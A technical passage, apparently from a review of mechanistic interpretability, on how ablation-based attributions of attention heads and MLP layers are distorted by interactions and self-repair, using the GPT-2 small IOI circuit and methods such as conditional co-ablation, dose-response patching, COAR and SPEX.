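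Noising ranks the name movers and their backups too low, because other heads supply much of the same information on the clean prompt. Seven of the eight backups rank in the top 26 by denoising, but only four by noising.

Denoising has the opposite fault. It ranks the previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads, and S-inhibition head 8.6, too low. These heads help the name movers attend to "Mary", but the corrupted prompt mentions neither Mary nor John. Restoring a signal about which name to avoid can therefore only shift attention among three unrelated names, which barely changes the logits of "Mary" and "John". A name mover's restored output, by contrast, already encodes "Mary".

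The top 26 heads by noising include 19 of the circuit's 26 heads, and the top 26 by denoising include 14. Together, the two lists contain 23 of the circuit's heads. The other three, the two negative name movers and backup head 11.2, lower the logit difference under both procedures, so ranking by absolute effect size would find them. Running both procedures with that ranking would therefore catch every head in this circuit, though the combined list also contains heads from outside it.

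### Benchmarks with too little interaction

Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on models made with Tracr, a tool that compiles a human-written program into the weights of a transformer. Unlike in GPT-2, the correct circuit in these models is known in advance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues computed INT for 129 such programs and found it near zero in 99 of them.

The later computation in these models consists of affine pieces joined at corners. INT is zero if all four runs fall on the same piece, but runs on different pieces can produce an interaction. For example, an AND neuron of the form ReLU(a + b − 1) produces one because its four runs fall on different sides of a corner.

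On the 99 programs, noising and denoising give nearly the same scores, so a method that ignores interactions is not penalized. A high score on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the method would work on a trained language model, where it may have to find heads like 9.6 or 8.6. The other 30 programs could be a useful test on their own, so it would help if benchmark designers reported those results separately.

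### Ablating the circuit and everything else

The same subtraction works for groups of heads. With replacement values from prompts about unrelated names, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the 26 circuit heads, the other 118 heads, and all 144:

| Heads ablated | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 circuit heads | 4.75 |
| The other 118 heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

If the two groups did not interact, ablating all 144 heads would have an effect of 4.75 + 1.44 = 6.19. The actual effect is 3.68, so the cross-interaction between the circuit and the rest is −2.52 (the rounded figures give −2.51).

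Removing the circuit alone does more damage than removing every head in the model. Only attention heads move information between positions, so when all of them are ablated, no information about Mary or John reaches the end of the prompt. The damage from this is 3.68. Ablating only the circuit does 1.07 more damage, so the 118 remaining heads now push the model towards the wrong name. With the circuit in place, the same heads help by 1.44. Their contribution changes sign, so no fixed score for them could be right in both situations.

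The circuit contributes 4.75 when the other heads are intact and 3.68 − 1.44 = 2.24 when they are ablated. If we treat the circuit as one large component, these are its noising and denoising scores. Their difference is its INT, about +2.5, which is the cross-interaction with its sign reversed.

The heads inside the circuit also interact. The noising scores of its 26 heads add up to 5.66, about 0.9 more than the damage from ablating them together. Much larger terms of opposite sign partly cancel in this sum, because it includes name movers whose single scores are far too low and chains of heads whose scores count the same effect several times.

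This result matters for evaluating circuits. Ablating everything outside the circuit causes a loss of 1.44, so the circuit retains about 60% of the effect. Ablating the circuit itself causes a loss of 4.75, or about 130% of the effect. Both results are correct, but they measure different things, and a paper that reports only one leaves out the interaction.

### When a small INT hides large interactions

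A component's INT combines its interactions with everything else in the model. Terms with opposite signs can cancel, as they do for the negative name movers.

Each of the eight pairs of an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover has a positive interaction in damage, from 0.112 to 0.630. The four pairs that include head 11.10 have interactions of 0.112, 0.249, 0.420 and 0.220, which add up to about 1.0. But the head's INT is only +0.021, so its interaction with the rest of the model as a whole is −0.021, and the other terms that involve it must add up to about −1. A researcher who looked only at its INT would wrongly conclude that the head works independently of the rest of the model.

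The positive pairs may arise because S-inhibition turns the negative name movers away from "John", as it does the name movers. The negative name movers would then attend mainly to "Mary" and lower the logit of the right answer. Without S-inhibition, they would attend to "John" more often and lower the logit of the wrong answer instead, which does less harm. The interactions fit this account but don't establish it. Path patching from the S-inhibition heads to the negative name movers' queries would test it directly.

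Pairwise measurements also corrected the description of a second circuit. In the "greater-than" task, GPT-2 small continues a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and the score compares the logits of endings above 32 with those of the rest. Hanna and colleagues had described the early MLP layers as a chain in which each layer relies on those before it, except that layer 2 does not rely on layer 1. In a pure chain, every interaction in damage should be negative. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found negative interactions of −0.29 to −0.39 between layer 0 and each of layers 1 to 3, and a slight one of −0.04 between layers 1 and 3.

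Layer 2 is an exception, with positive interactions of 0.22 with layer 1 and 0.13 with layer 3. Ablating layer 1 lowers the score by 0.374 and ablating layer 2 lowers it by 0.517, but ablating both lowers it by 1.107, more than the sum of the two. Layers 1 and 2 evidently overlap in function, which the single ablations did not show. The signs of the interactions stayed the same when the researchers used resampling instead of mean ablation.

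### Reporting the interaction or removing it

Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that researchers should treat INT as a diagnostic and not try to remove it, partly for practical reasons. Ranking by denoising removes INT from the score but misses half the circuit, and fully controlling for interactions would require searching over combinations of components, which is infeasible for large models. Computing INT requires only the noising and denoising runs that a careful study would do anyway.

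The other part of the case follows Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*. They object to treating the interaction as a statistical nuisance, and compare two kinds of disease. Acid reflux inflames the oesophagus, and the inflammation can lead to cancer. In their simplified account, the inflammation heals if the reflux stops, so it causes cancer only while the reflux is present, and the effect is all interaction. Radiation can damage the gonads permanently, and the damage causes infertility whether or not the exposure continues, so the effect is pure mediation. A doctor would want to know which kind of disease a patient had, and a score that removed the interaction would assign no effect to the inflammation.

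Duplicate-token head 3.0 has a denoising score of zero, and its whole effect of 0.544 is INT, because the signal it sends is useful only when the names it refers to are in the prompt. Subtracting INT from this head's score would therefore discard the head's function.

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* is less convincing on whether INT can reveal what an unfamiliar head does. The sign and size of INT sort many heads of the IOI circuit by role. Name movers have a high PIE and a negative INT, while the heads that feed the S-inhibition heads have a near-zero or negative PIE and a positive INT. But the roles were already known, and the sorting still has exceptions. Three of the eight backup heads lack the expected negative INT, and the sign of a backup head's INT does not predict whether it responds when the name movers are ablated. Nobody has yet shown that researchers could use INT values to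 correctly identify the roles of heads in an unexplored model.

The IOI circuit is also an unusually favourable case, as the paper acknowledges. Its heads fall into groups with distinct jobs, whereas a task whose computation is spread thinly over many components would give INT values that mix several relationships. Scores also vary across prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of the PIE is larger than the absolute value of its mean, so a head's average score can be a poor guide to what it does on a given sentence.

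INT also depends on the corrupted prompt. When the names are swapped, INT is nearly zero, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues note that the duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads would then go unnoticed. A small INT may mean either that a component works alone or that the two prompts were too similar to show what it does. A study that uses INT as a check should therefore compute it for more than one kind of corruption.

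*Slaying the Hydra* instead changes the score itself. Noising the IOI name movers as a group gave an effect of 0.14, compared with 0.74 for the backups, so scoring whole groups does not by itself solve the ranking problem. The researchers then held randomly chosen later components at their clean values during the ablation, so that those components could not compensate, and averaged over many such choices. The name movers' score rose to 1.16 and the backups' fell to 0.60, an ordering that matches the accepted account of the circuit. However, the new score measures only how much a group contributes when part of the model is held fixed. Predicting the effect of an actual ablation of the name movers still requires the original 0.14.

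## Self-repair: how other components offset a removed one

The three name movers contribute more to the right answer than any other group of heads in the IOI circuit, yet ablating all three barely harms GPT-2 small. Gong and colleagues calculated each head's direct contribution to the logit difference, first in the intact model and then with the name movers set to zero:

| Direct contribution from | Intact model | Name movers ablated | Change |
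|---|---|---|---|
| The 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| The 8 backup name movers | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.17 |
| Whole model's logit difference | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

The rows for the heads do not add up exactly to the last row, because MLP layers contribute too.

The model loses a direct contribution of 2.52, but its logit difference falls by only 0.28 because changes in other components make up for nearly nine tenths of the loss. About half of this self-repair comes from the backup name movers. The rest comes from the other 133 heads, which on balance lower the logit difference in the intact model and raise it once the name movers are removed.

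Researchers disagree about whether these heads have a reserve capacity that becomes active only when the name movers fail, or whether they respond to the name movers in the same way all along.

### From backup heads to the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads in 2022, when they ablated the name movers and the model still named the right person. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues reported similar behaviour in a much larger model, a 7-billion-parameter member of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used prompts that called for facts the model knew, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which should continue with "baseball".

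They measured the importance of every attention layer and MLP layer in two ways, both based on the logit of the model's top prediction. The first was the layer's direct effect on that logit, with the final normalization divisor held fixed. The second was its ablation effect, which is how much the logit fell under resample ablation, averaged over 15 replacement prompts.

For most prompts and layers, the ablation effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because ablating a layer also deprives later layers of information. The two measures were also poorly correlated, except in the late layers, which have few layers after them to respond.

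To find out why, McGrath and colleagues recalculated every layer's direct effect after each ablation. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the right answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Several late MLP layers, which lowered the logit of the top prediction in the intact model, lowered it less after the ablation.

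McGrath and colleagues call these individual examples largely anecdotal. The examples also do not show whether layer 20 only restores the logit or also supplies information that later layers would have read from layer 18. They do count against dropout as an explanation for self-repair, because this model was trained without it. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, which would reward a model for developing backups.

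### Components that push back

The late MLP layers offset part of the loss without taking over the removed component's function. They had been counteracting the attention layers' output, and after the ablation there was less of it to counteract.

Head 10.7, one of the two negative name movers in the IOI circuit, seems to behave similarly. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) credit McDougall and colleagues with showing that this head suppresses whatever token the model is predicting, a behaviour known as copy suppression. When the name movers favour "Mary", the head suppresses "Mary". Without the name movers, the model favours "Mary" less strongly, so the head suppresses it less.

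It can be hard to tell this from a true backup, as a toy example shows. Suppose a primary head adds 3 to the score. In one model, a later head acts as a counterweight, subtracting 0.4 times whatever the primary head adds. In another, a later head acts as a reserve, adding 1.2 if the primary head is missing and nothing otherwise.

| | Counterweight | Reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Intact score | 1.8 | 3 |
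| Damage from ablating the primary head | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Damage from ablating the later head | −1.2 | 0 |
| Damage from ablating both | 1.8 | 3 |
| Interaction | +1.2 | +1.2 |

In both models, ablating the primary head causes a drop of 1.8 instead of 3, and the interaction is the same. The models differ in the later head's effect while the primary head is working, which is harmful if the later head is a counterweight and zero if it is a reserve.

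Rushing and Nanda studied self-repair more systematically in 2024. According to a summary by Ahmad and colleagues, Rushing and Nanda traced part of it to the rescaling in layer normalization and part to a small number of neurons in late MLP layers that counteract an upstream head, and do so less when it is ablated. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism. Two papers from 2026 look for more regular patterns in self-repair.

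### Scoring heads by how much their effect grows

Gong and colleagues' method, conditional co-ablation, starts from a set of heads that the researcher already believes to be doing the job, such as the name movers. It then ranks every other head by how much the effect of ablating it grows once that set is gone:

growth = E(effect of ablating the head with the set removed) − E(effect of ablating the head in the intact model)

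An "effect" here is a list of changes, one for each logit in the vocabulary, and E is a measure of its size. If v_i is the change in token i's logit and p_i is that token's probability in the intact model, then

E = Σ p_i × (v_i − v̄)², where v̄ = Σ p_i v_i

This is the variance of the logit changes, weighted toward likely tokens and averaged over prompts. If an ablation changes every logit by the same amount, the model's predictions stay the same and the variance is zero, as it should be. Scoring the 141 heads other than the name movers takes 283 ablated runs, two for each head and one with only the name movers ablated.

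Gong and colleagues prove that scores from the intact model alone can miss a backup completely. In their example, the output is

q + (1 − q) × b

where q is 1 while the primary set is present and 0 once it has been removed, and b is the activation of a backup. Another component, n, has no influence on the output. In the intact model, b and n both have an activation of 1.

When q = 1, the output is 1 regardless of b's value, so neither ablating b nor changing it slightly has any effect. The same is true of n. The two components have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect, so any score based only on these is the same for both. When q = 0, the output equals b, so ablating b lowers the output from 1 to 0, while ablating n still has no effect.

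In GPT-2 small, ablating the two groups of heads separately and together gives clear evidence of redundancy:

| Heads ablated | Sum of single damages | Joint damage |
|---|---|---|
| The 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| The 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

The heads within each group have nearly additive effects, but the groups interact with each other, by 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = +0.72. Even with all eleven heads removed, the model keeps about half its original logit difference, so components outside these groups also contribute to it.

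Gong and colleagues tested the ranking by calculating its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941, where guessing would score 0.5. The best standard attribution method they ran on the intact model scored 0.665. Ranking heads by the size of their effect after removal, without subtracting their effect in the intact model, scored 0.758, so most of the improvement comes from comparing the two states.

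The result also depends on removing the right heads. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, Gong and colleagues picked the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in how much removing them hurt task performance and shifted the model's output. Removing these sets gave an average AUC of 0.40, while removing a single name mover gave 0.94. The researcher therefore does not need to know the whole primary set in advance.

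### How much the backup scores establish

The ranking has an AUC of 0.941 but is weaker at the top, which is the part a researcher would use. Only four of the eight backups rank in the top eight, and six in the top 20. The test is also somewhat circular, because Wang and colleagues had identified the backups by ablating the name movers.

Gong and colleagues address the circularity by making another list without removing anything. They looked for heads that attend to the right name and copy it but contribute little in the intact model. They found five, of which three are on the original list and two, 11.1 and 11.6, are not. Conditional co-ablation recovered these five with an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for single ablation.

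This second list also shows that the intact model contains more information about backups than the proof might suggest. The proof covers activations, gradients and ablations of one component at a time, but not attention patterns. Ranking heads by how strongly they attend to the right name from the end of the prompt identifies the backups with an AUC of 0.96, without any ablation. Ranking them by how closely the size of their output correlates with that of the name movers gives 0.93. A researcher who knew what kind of head to look for could find most of the backups without ablating anything, but someone studying an unfamiliar behaviour might not know what to look for.

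A different experiment measures how much of the repair a set of heads actually carries. With the name movers ablated, Gong and colleagues held eight other heads at the outputs they had in the intact model, so that those heads could not respond to the loss. The further fall in the logit difference was:

| Heads prevented from responding | Further fall |
|---|---|
| The 8 documented backups | 0.57 |
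| Top 8 by conditional co-ablation | 0.90 |
| Top 8 by change in direct contribution | 1.62 |
| Top 8 by similarity of activity to the name movers | 1.97 |
| Top 8 by a gradient method on the intact model | 1.36 |
| 8 random heads | 0.27 |

The documented backup heads contribute to self-repair, but several other sets contribute more. The gradient method's top eight heads include none of the documented backups, yet preventing those eight from responding causes a fall more than twice as large as preventing the backups from responding. The set chosen by change in direct contribution repeatedly includes head 10.7. Gong and colleagues caution that a larger fall does not make a set a better match for the backup branch, which is fair if the aim is to find that branch. But these figures suggest that a search for the sources of self-repair should go well beyond the backup heads.

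Conditional co-ablation is poorly suited to that wider search because it looks for heads whose effects grow, and E squares the changes, which discards their direction. Suppose a counterweight lowers the logit difference by 1.25 in the intact model and raises it by 0.27 after the name movers are removed. Its contribution has risen by 1.52, but the size of its effect has shrunk, so its growth by this measure would be negative.

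Evidence beyond the IOI backups is weaker. Gong and colleagues compared each head's growth score with the repair it contributed on new prompts, for 12 combinations of prompt template and removed head group. The correlation was positive in 11 of them but averaged only 0.12. They also tested eight other models, from 160 million to 8 billion parameters, on repeated random tokens. Removing each model's four strongest induction heads did more damage when they also removed ten heads chosen by the method than when they also removed ten random heads. Averaged over model families, the gain over random choice was 6.7-fold, but two gradient methods that used only the intact model achieved 6.6-fold and 6.9-fold. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, raised all three averages considerably, with gains of about 22-fold.

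### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues propose that later components always respond in a fixed proportion to an earlier one, and that ablation only makes this response visible. Self-repair would then need no backup components. To test this, they gradually vary the strength of a signal instead of deleting its source.

Their main task is judging whether a statement is true or false. Each true statement has a false partner that differs only in the fact asserted. In each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families), they found one or two MLP neurons that account for 53–57% of the model's preference for the right verdict. They call these neurons the core.

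For each pair of statements, they take the midpoint between a core neuron's activations on the two. The dose λ then says where any replacement value lies:

λ = (replacement value − midpoint) / (original value − midpoint)

The original value has a dose of +1, the midpoint 0, and the partner's value −1. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 3. Zero ablation gives a dose of (0 − 3)/(5 − 3) = −1.5. Zero ablation therefore inserts a signal for "false" that is stronger than the false statement's own, rather than removing the signal for "true". If another pair has activations of 3.5 and 2.5, zero ablation gives a dose of −6.

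On this view, researchers who ablate a component give a different dose on each prompt, and they don't choose the dose. Mean ablation is neutral on average if the reference prompts are balanced, but individual pairs received doses with magnitudes as high as 5.1. Resampling from a balanced set tends to give a dose near +1 or −1, depending on whether the donor statement has the same answer. This would help explain why McGrath and colleagues found large differences between replacement prompts.

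To measure a later unit's contribution at a given dose, Ahmad and colleagues swap its activation for the one it has on the partner statement, where the core receives the mirror-image dose. The contribution E is the resulting fall in the model's preference for the right verdict. (This is a different quantity from Gong and colleagues' E.) They find that it roughly follows a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γ × λ

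Here "own" is what the unit contributes when the core carries no signal, and γ is how strongly its contribution depends on the core. A unit with negative γ is a counterweight, and a unit with positive γ is a relay, which passes on the core's signal.

For one neuron in layer 38 of Gemma, own is −0.33 on true statements and γ is −0.73. In the intact model (λ = 1) the neuron contributes −1.06, so it works against the right answer. It contributes −0.33 when the signal is removed (λ = 0) and +0.40 when the signal is inverted (λ = −1). An experimenter who compared only the first two contributions would see a rise of 0.73 after an ablation and might call it compensation, although according to the equation the neuron still responds to the core at the same rate.

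### How well the straight line holds

Ahmad and colleagues listed units whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity before measuring any response to a dose. A unit is a neuron or another direction that a layer writes to the stream. Of the 81 units downstream of a core, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. These were 52 counterweights and 16 relays, though that ratio may reflect how they chose the units. Of the other 13, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the statistical cut-off.

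They fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested it at +½ and −½. The typical error was 9% of the unit's range of responses, and the lines explained from 65% of the variance in Mistral to 91% in Llama. Beyond a dose of −1, the responses level off and the equation fails.

This shows that the responses are smooth, but it is weaker evidence that they are linear. The test doses lie between the fitted ones, so any gentle curve would fit them fairly well. A quadratic curve fitted the new points better than the line, with about one-sixth of the squared error relative to the noise. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that the line is a good first approximation.

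The weights provide further support. Within each model, the size of a unit's γ correlates at 0.55 to 0.82 with how closely the direction the core writes to aligns with the directions the unit reads from. This correlation is expected if the coupling is a permanent feature of the network. However, alignment does not predict γ's sign, and it tracks a unit's effect in the intact model about as well as it tracks γ.

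Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the changes they checked. This is consistent with Rushing and Nanda's findings, because replacing an activation with another need not shorten the residual stream the way deleting it does. Gong and colleagues did delete the name movers. When they held the normalization divisors at their values from the intact model, the backups kept 81% of their growth.

Ahmad and colleagues then applied the method to IOI in GPT-2 small, using pairs of prompts with the two names swapped. The core was name movers 9.6 and 9.9. Ten heads from the circuit are in later layers and can therefore respond. Seven of them followed the line, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, −0.886, compared with −0.127 for the next steepest.

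Of the three exceptions, heads 10.1 and 10.6 hardly responded. The response of head 11.10, the other negative name mover, was curved, but it became nearly linear when the researchers controlled head 10.7 along with the core. Head 11.10 therefore appears to respond to the core largely through 10.7.

A head with a negative slope can still help the intact model, so the word "counterweight" can mislead here. For example, a head with an own contribution of 0.10 and a slope of −0.05 contributes 0.05 normally and 0.10 once the signal is gone. It helps in both states, and Gong and colleagues could reasonably call it a backup.

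### Which heads respond to losing the name movers

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the same dependence with ordinary patching. They replaced the three name movers' outputs with values from a prompt about unrelated names, and compared the damage from ablating each other head before and after. Three of the four backups that most resemble name movers (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10) did about the same damage in both cases. This seems to conflict with the idea that backups take over, but it agrees well with the slopes from the dose experiment:

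| Head | Role | Rise in damage once the name movers are ablated | Slope γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | 1.52 | −0.886 |
| 11.2 | Backup | 0.60 | −0.127 |
| 10.2 | Backup | 0.26 | −0.084 |
| 10.6 | Backup | 0.10 | −0.012 (not distinguishable from 0) |
| 11.9 | Backup | 0.07 | −0.018 |
| 10.10 | Backup | 0.02 or less in size | −0.018 |
| 10.1 | Backup | 0.02 or less in size | −0.004 (not distinguishable from 0) |
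| 9.0 | Backup | 0.02 or less in size | Cannot respond |

Both methods rank the same three heads highest, in the same order, despite using different prompts and replacement values. The top two, 10.7 and 11.2, lower performance in the intact model but raise it once the name movers are removed. The backup heads that most resemble name movers barely change after the removal, and they seem to do a modest amount of name-moving whether or not the name movers are present.

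Wang and colleagues' list of backups explains part of the apparent conflict. Heads 9.0 and 9.7 are in the same layer as name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and come before the third name mover, 10.0, so they receive no input from any name mover and their outputs cannot change when the name movers are ablated. Wang and colleagues included them because they chose heads by the size of their direct effect after the ablation, not by how much that effect had grown. The list also omits head 11.6, which Ahmad and colleagues count as a backup and where they found the fourth-largest slope (−0.058). Head 11.6 is also one of the two extra heads that Gong and colleagues found without removing anything.

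The choice of score explains more of the difference between the two results. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured changes in the logit difference between two names, whereas Gong and colleagues measured changes across the whole vocabulary. For each of the eight backups, less than 1% of the effect Gong and colleagues measured lies along the direction between the two names. A backup's effect on other tokens could therefore grow a lot while its effect on the logit difference stayed the same. An AUC of 0.941 is also consistent with a few backups not responding, since two of the eight rank below 20th.

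The form of ablation probably matters less for the ranking. Conditional co-ablation gave an AUC of 0.94 to 0.97 whether Gong and colleagues replaced outputs with zeros, averages, random samples or artificial noise, but they did not try values from prompts about unrelated names.

For an individual head, the replacement value may still matter. Head 10.6's direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21 when the name movers were set to zero, and the head responded slightly to the unrelated names. It did not measurably respond when Ahmad and colleagues exchanged the two names. An exchange keeps whatever the name movers' outputs share across the two prompts, perhaps including the information that a name should come next. If 10.6 responds to that shared part, only the other two ablations would reveal it. Running all three on the same prompts, with the same score, would test this.

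### What each account predicts

If the backups were a reserve that switched on at some level of failure, removing the name movers gradually should have little effect on them at first and then a large one. If they respond in proportion, equal steps should produce equal changes. Gong and colleagues ran this experiment by scaling down the name movers' outputs:

| Share of name-mover output removed | Size of backup outputs, relative to intact | Average damage from then ablating one backup |
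|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 0.047 |
| 25% | 1.038 | 0.062 |
| 50% | 1.077 | 0.076 |
| 75% | 1.114 | 0.090 |
| 100% | 1.150 | 0.104 |

They describe this as graded recruitment, but the steps are almost exactly equal, as the dose account predicts. The average backup is also already active at the start, and its importance roughly doubles while its output grows by only 15%. But these are averages over eight heads and many prompts, and heads that switched on at different points could average out to a straight line. Curves for individual heads on individual prompts would show whether that happened.

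The accounts also differ on higher-order interactions. If a head responds in proportion to the total signal from the name movers, its response to losing all three should be close to the sum of its responses to losing each one. If it responds only when all three are lost, the higher-order term would be large. Gong and colleagues ranked heads using only the pairwise terms with each name mover and got an AUC of 0.927, compared with 0.941 for the full method. Pairwise terms therefore rank the backups nearly as well as the full method, though this does not show that they predict the size of each response.

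Neither result rules out true reserves elsewhere. Ahmad and colleagues say their findings do not exclude a component that has almost no coupling in the intact model and becomes active only under ablation. They tested the straight line on one true-or-false task, read at a single answer position, and on ten heads in GPT-2 small. Longer generated answers and recovery after attempts to remove knowledge from a model remain untested.

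The dose account better describes how heads in the IOI circuit respond, because the largest responses come from heads that were already opposing the answer and the backups respond in even steps. If this holds more widely, self-repair is comparatively manageable, because a researcher could estimate one slope for each later component and use it to predict the response to partial as well as complete removal, within the range where the response is linear. Finding a true reserve would still require removing the right set of components first.

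## Searching for interactions among many components

Conditional co-ablation finds the backups of heads that a researcher already suspects of performing a particular function. Without that starting point, the researcher has to search for components that interact, and the number of candidate groups grows very quickly with the size of the group and the number of heads. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about 2 × 10^43 subsets of all sizes. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, which form 523,776 pairs and about 178 million triples.

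In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) needed about 1.7 seconds to test the instruction-tuned version of that Llama model on 120 exam questions with one set of heads ablated. At that speed, one graphics processor would take about ten days to test every pair of heads and more than nine years to test every triple. Researchers therefore ablate many components at once and try to work out from the results which ones interact.

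### Checking a whole group

MacLeod and colleagues suggest the test that needs the fewest runs. It compares the damage from ablating a whole group of components with the sum of the damages from ablating each one alone. For 20 heads, this takes 21 ablated runs, whereas testing every pair takes 190 runs on top of the 20 single ones. The test can miss interactions that cancel each other out.

Suppose a score is 1 if head A or head B is present, plus another 1 if heads C and D are both present. Ablating only A or only B doesn't change the score, while ablating only C or only D lowers it by 1.

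| Heads ablated | Joint damage | Sum of single damages |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1 | 0 |
| C, D | 1 | 2 |
| A, B, C, D | 2 | 2 |

The group of four passes the test because its two pairs have interactions of +1 and −1, which cancel. A group can also pass because the components it interacts with are outside it. The three IOI name movers nearly pass because the backups, with which they interact strongly, are outside the group.

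Repeating the test on random subsets of the four heads would reveal the cancellation, because some subsets would include A and B but not both C and D. The methods below all use some form of random joint ablation.

### Fitting a linear model to random ablations

Shah, Ilyas and Madry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, introduced a method called COAR, short for component attribution via regression. It ablates a random subset of components, always of the same size, and records the model's output. After many repetitions, it fits a linear model to the results:

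predicted output = b + Σ θ × x, summed over all components

Here x is 1 if a component is intact and 0 if it is ablated, and the coefficient θ is that component's estimated contribution.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, applied this to ten models that answer questions about images. The models had to name the main object in a picture, and ablating a head stopped it from carrying information from the picture to the text. Ablating one head at a time revealed little. In 80% of cases, no single head in LLaVA-1.5-7B, one of the ten models, accounted for more than 5% of the effect. The researchers then ran 10,000 random ablations for each picture, disabling 75% of the heads each time. In each of the ten models, the linear model explained more than 77% of the variance in the results of held-out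 ablations, on average.

Each coefficient is a head's average effect over random states of the other heads, so it depends on how many heads the experiment ablates. For a gate with two inputs, one can work out the coefficient exactly:

| Share of heads ablated | Coefficient of each AND input | Coefficient of each OR input |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.75 |

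With most heads ablated, the other input of an OR is usually missing, so each input gets a large coefficient. If many of the heads that single ablations missed were redundant, this would explain how the linear model found them. It also fits Kim and colleagues' finding that the method worked better when they ablated more than half of the heads. However, ablating most heads also makes the inputs of an AND look unimportant.

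A linear model can fit well even when interactions are large. At 75% ablation, it explains 86% of the variance of an OR, even though neither input matters while the other is present. In the same study, Kim and colleagues found better evidence about interactions. They counted how many of the top-ranked heads they had to keep, with all others ablated, to preserve 80% of the effect, and how many they had to ablate, with all others intact, to reduce the effect to 20%. If the heads' contributions simply added up, the two numbers would be equal. The second was much larger, and the gap grew with model size, as one would expect if other heads could compensate for the missing ones.

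A nonlinear model can represent interactions that the linear one averages out. An abstract from Mila, a Canadian AI research institute, describes a version of COAR that uses a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, which combines learned functions of one variable. The researchers approximate the trained network with a formula and compute its mixed derivatives, which describe how changing one component alters the effect of another. Their results are preliminary and come from image classifiers. *Higher Order Component Attribution via Learned Surrogates in High Energy Physics* (2026) takes a similar approach to a network that classifies jets of particles, but despite its title, it varies the network's inputs rather than its internal components.

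### How SPEX finds interactions without testing every set

Kang and colleagues built SPEX for words and sentences, but the procedure works for any parts that a researcher can switch off. It writes the score as a sum of the Fourier terms introduced earlier:

score = Σ F(T) × (−1)^(number of parts in T that are ablated), over all sets T

A set's term adds F(T) to the score when an even number of its parts are ablated, and subtracts it when the number is odd. For gates with two inputs, the terms are:

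| Gate | Constant | A | B | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | +0.25 |
| OR | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

Both gates have the same single terms, so a linear model fitted at 50% ablation cannot distinguish them. Adding the pairwise term makes this possible because its sign differs between the gates.

SPEX estimates the large terms in four steps:

1. It draws eight random sets of parts and combines them in every possible way, which gives 256 masks. A mask is a choice of which parts to ablate. SPEX prepares three such groups of masks and runs the model on each mask.
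2. It converts each group's 256 scores into 256 sums, each of which mixes many of the unknown terms. If only a few terms are large, most of these sums contain at most one of them.
3. It repeats each group with certain parts switched in every mask, so that ablated parts become intact and intact parts become ablated. A switch reverses the sign of a term if it affects an odd number of that term's parts. For the set of parts 2 and 5, switching part 2 reverses the sign and switching part 3 does not. The pattern of reversals over several switches therefore identifies the set.
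4. Each set it identifies helps to separate the mixed sums in the other two groups. SPEX repeats the procedure until its estimates settle.

SPEX chooses the switches using an error-correcting code, a scheme for recovering messages sent over a noisy channel. It can therefore identify a set even if noise has flipped some of the signs.

One hundred parts can form about 79 million sets of up to five. According to Butler and colleagues, SPEX needs about 20,000 runs to find the important ones. Using so few runs depends on the second step, and the method fails if so many terms are large that most sums contain several of them.

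### Why one might expect few large interactions

A theorem about input variables supports the assumption that few interactions are large. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, proved it for Möbius terms counted by restoring, under three conditions:

- No interaction involves more than a fixed number of inputs.
- On average, the network becomes more confident as more of the input is visible.
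- Its confidence does not collapse when part of the input is hidden. If m inputs produce a certain average gain in confidence, then a smaller number m′ must produce at least (m′/m)^p times that gain, for some constant p.

Under these conditions, the number of large interactions among sets of a given size grows roughly like n^p for n inputs, usually far more slowly than the number of sets does. The limit becomes much looser if the positive and negative interactions for sets of that size almost cancel.

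Ren and colleagues tested three language models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters on 1,000 sentences, masking ten selected words in each. Of the 1,024 subsets of those ten words, an average of 29 to 51, depending on the model, had an interaction stronger than 5% of the largest one. The theorem's upper bound was about 180 to 290. The constant p was around 0.9 to 1.5. Between 10% and 15% of the sentences did not meet the second condition, and these had more large interactions, about 43 to 80 on average.

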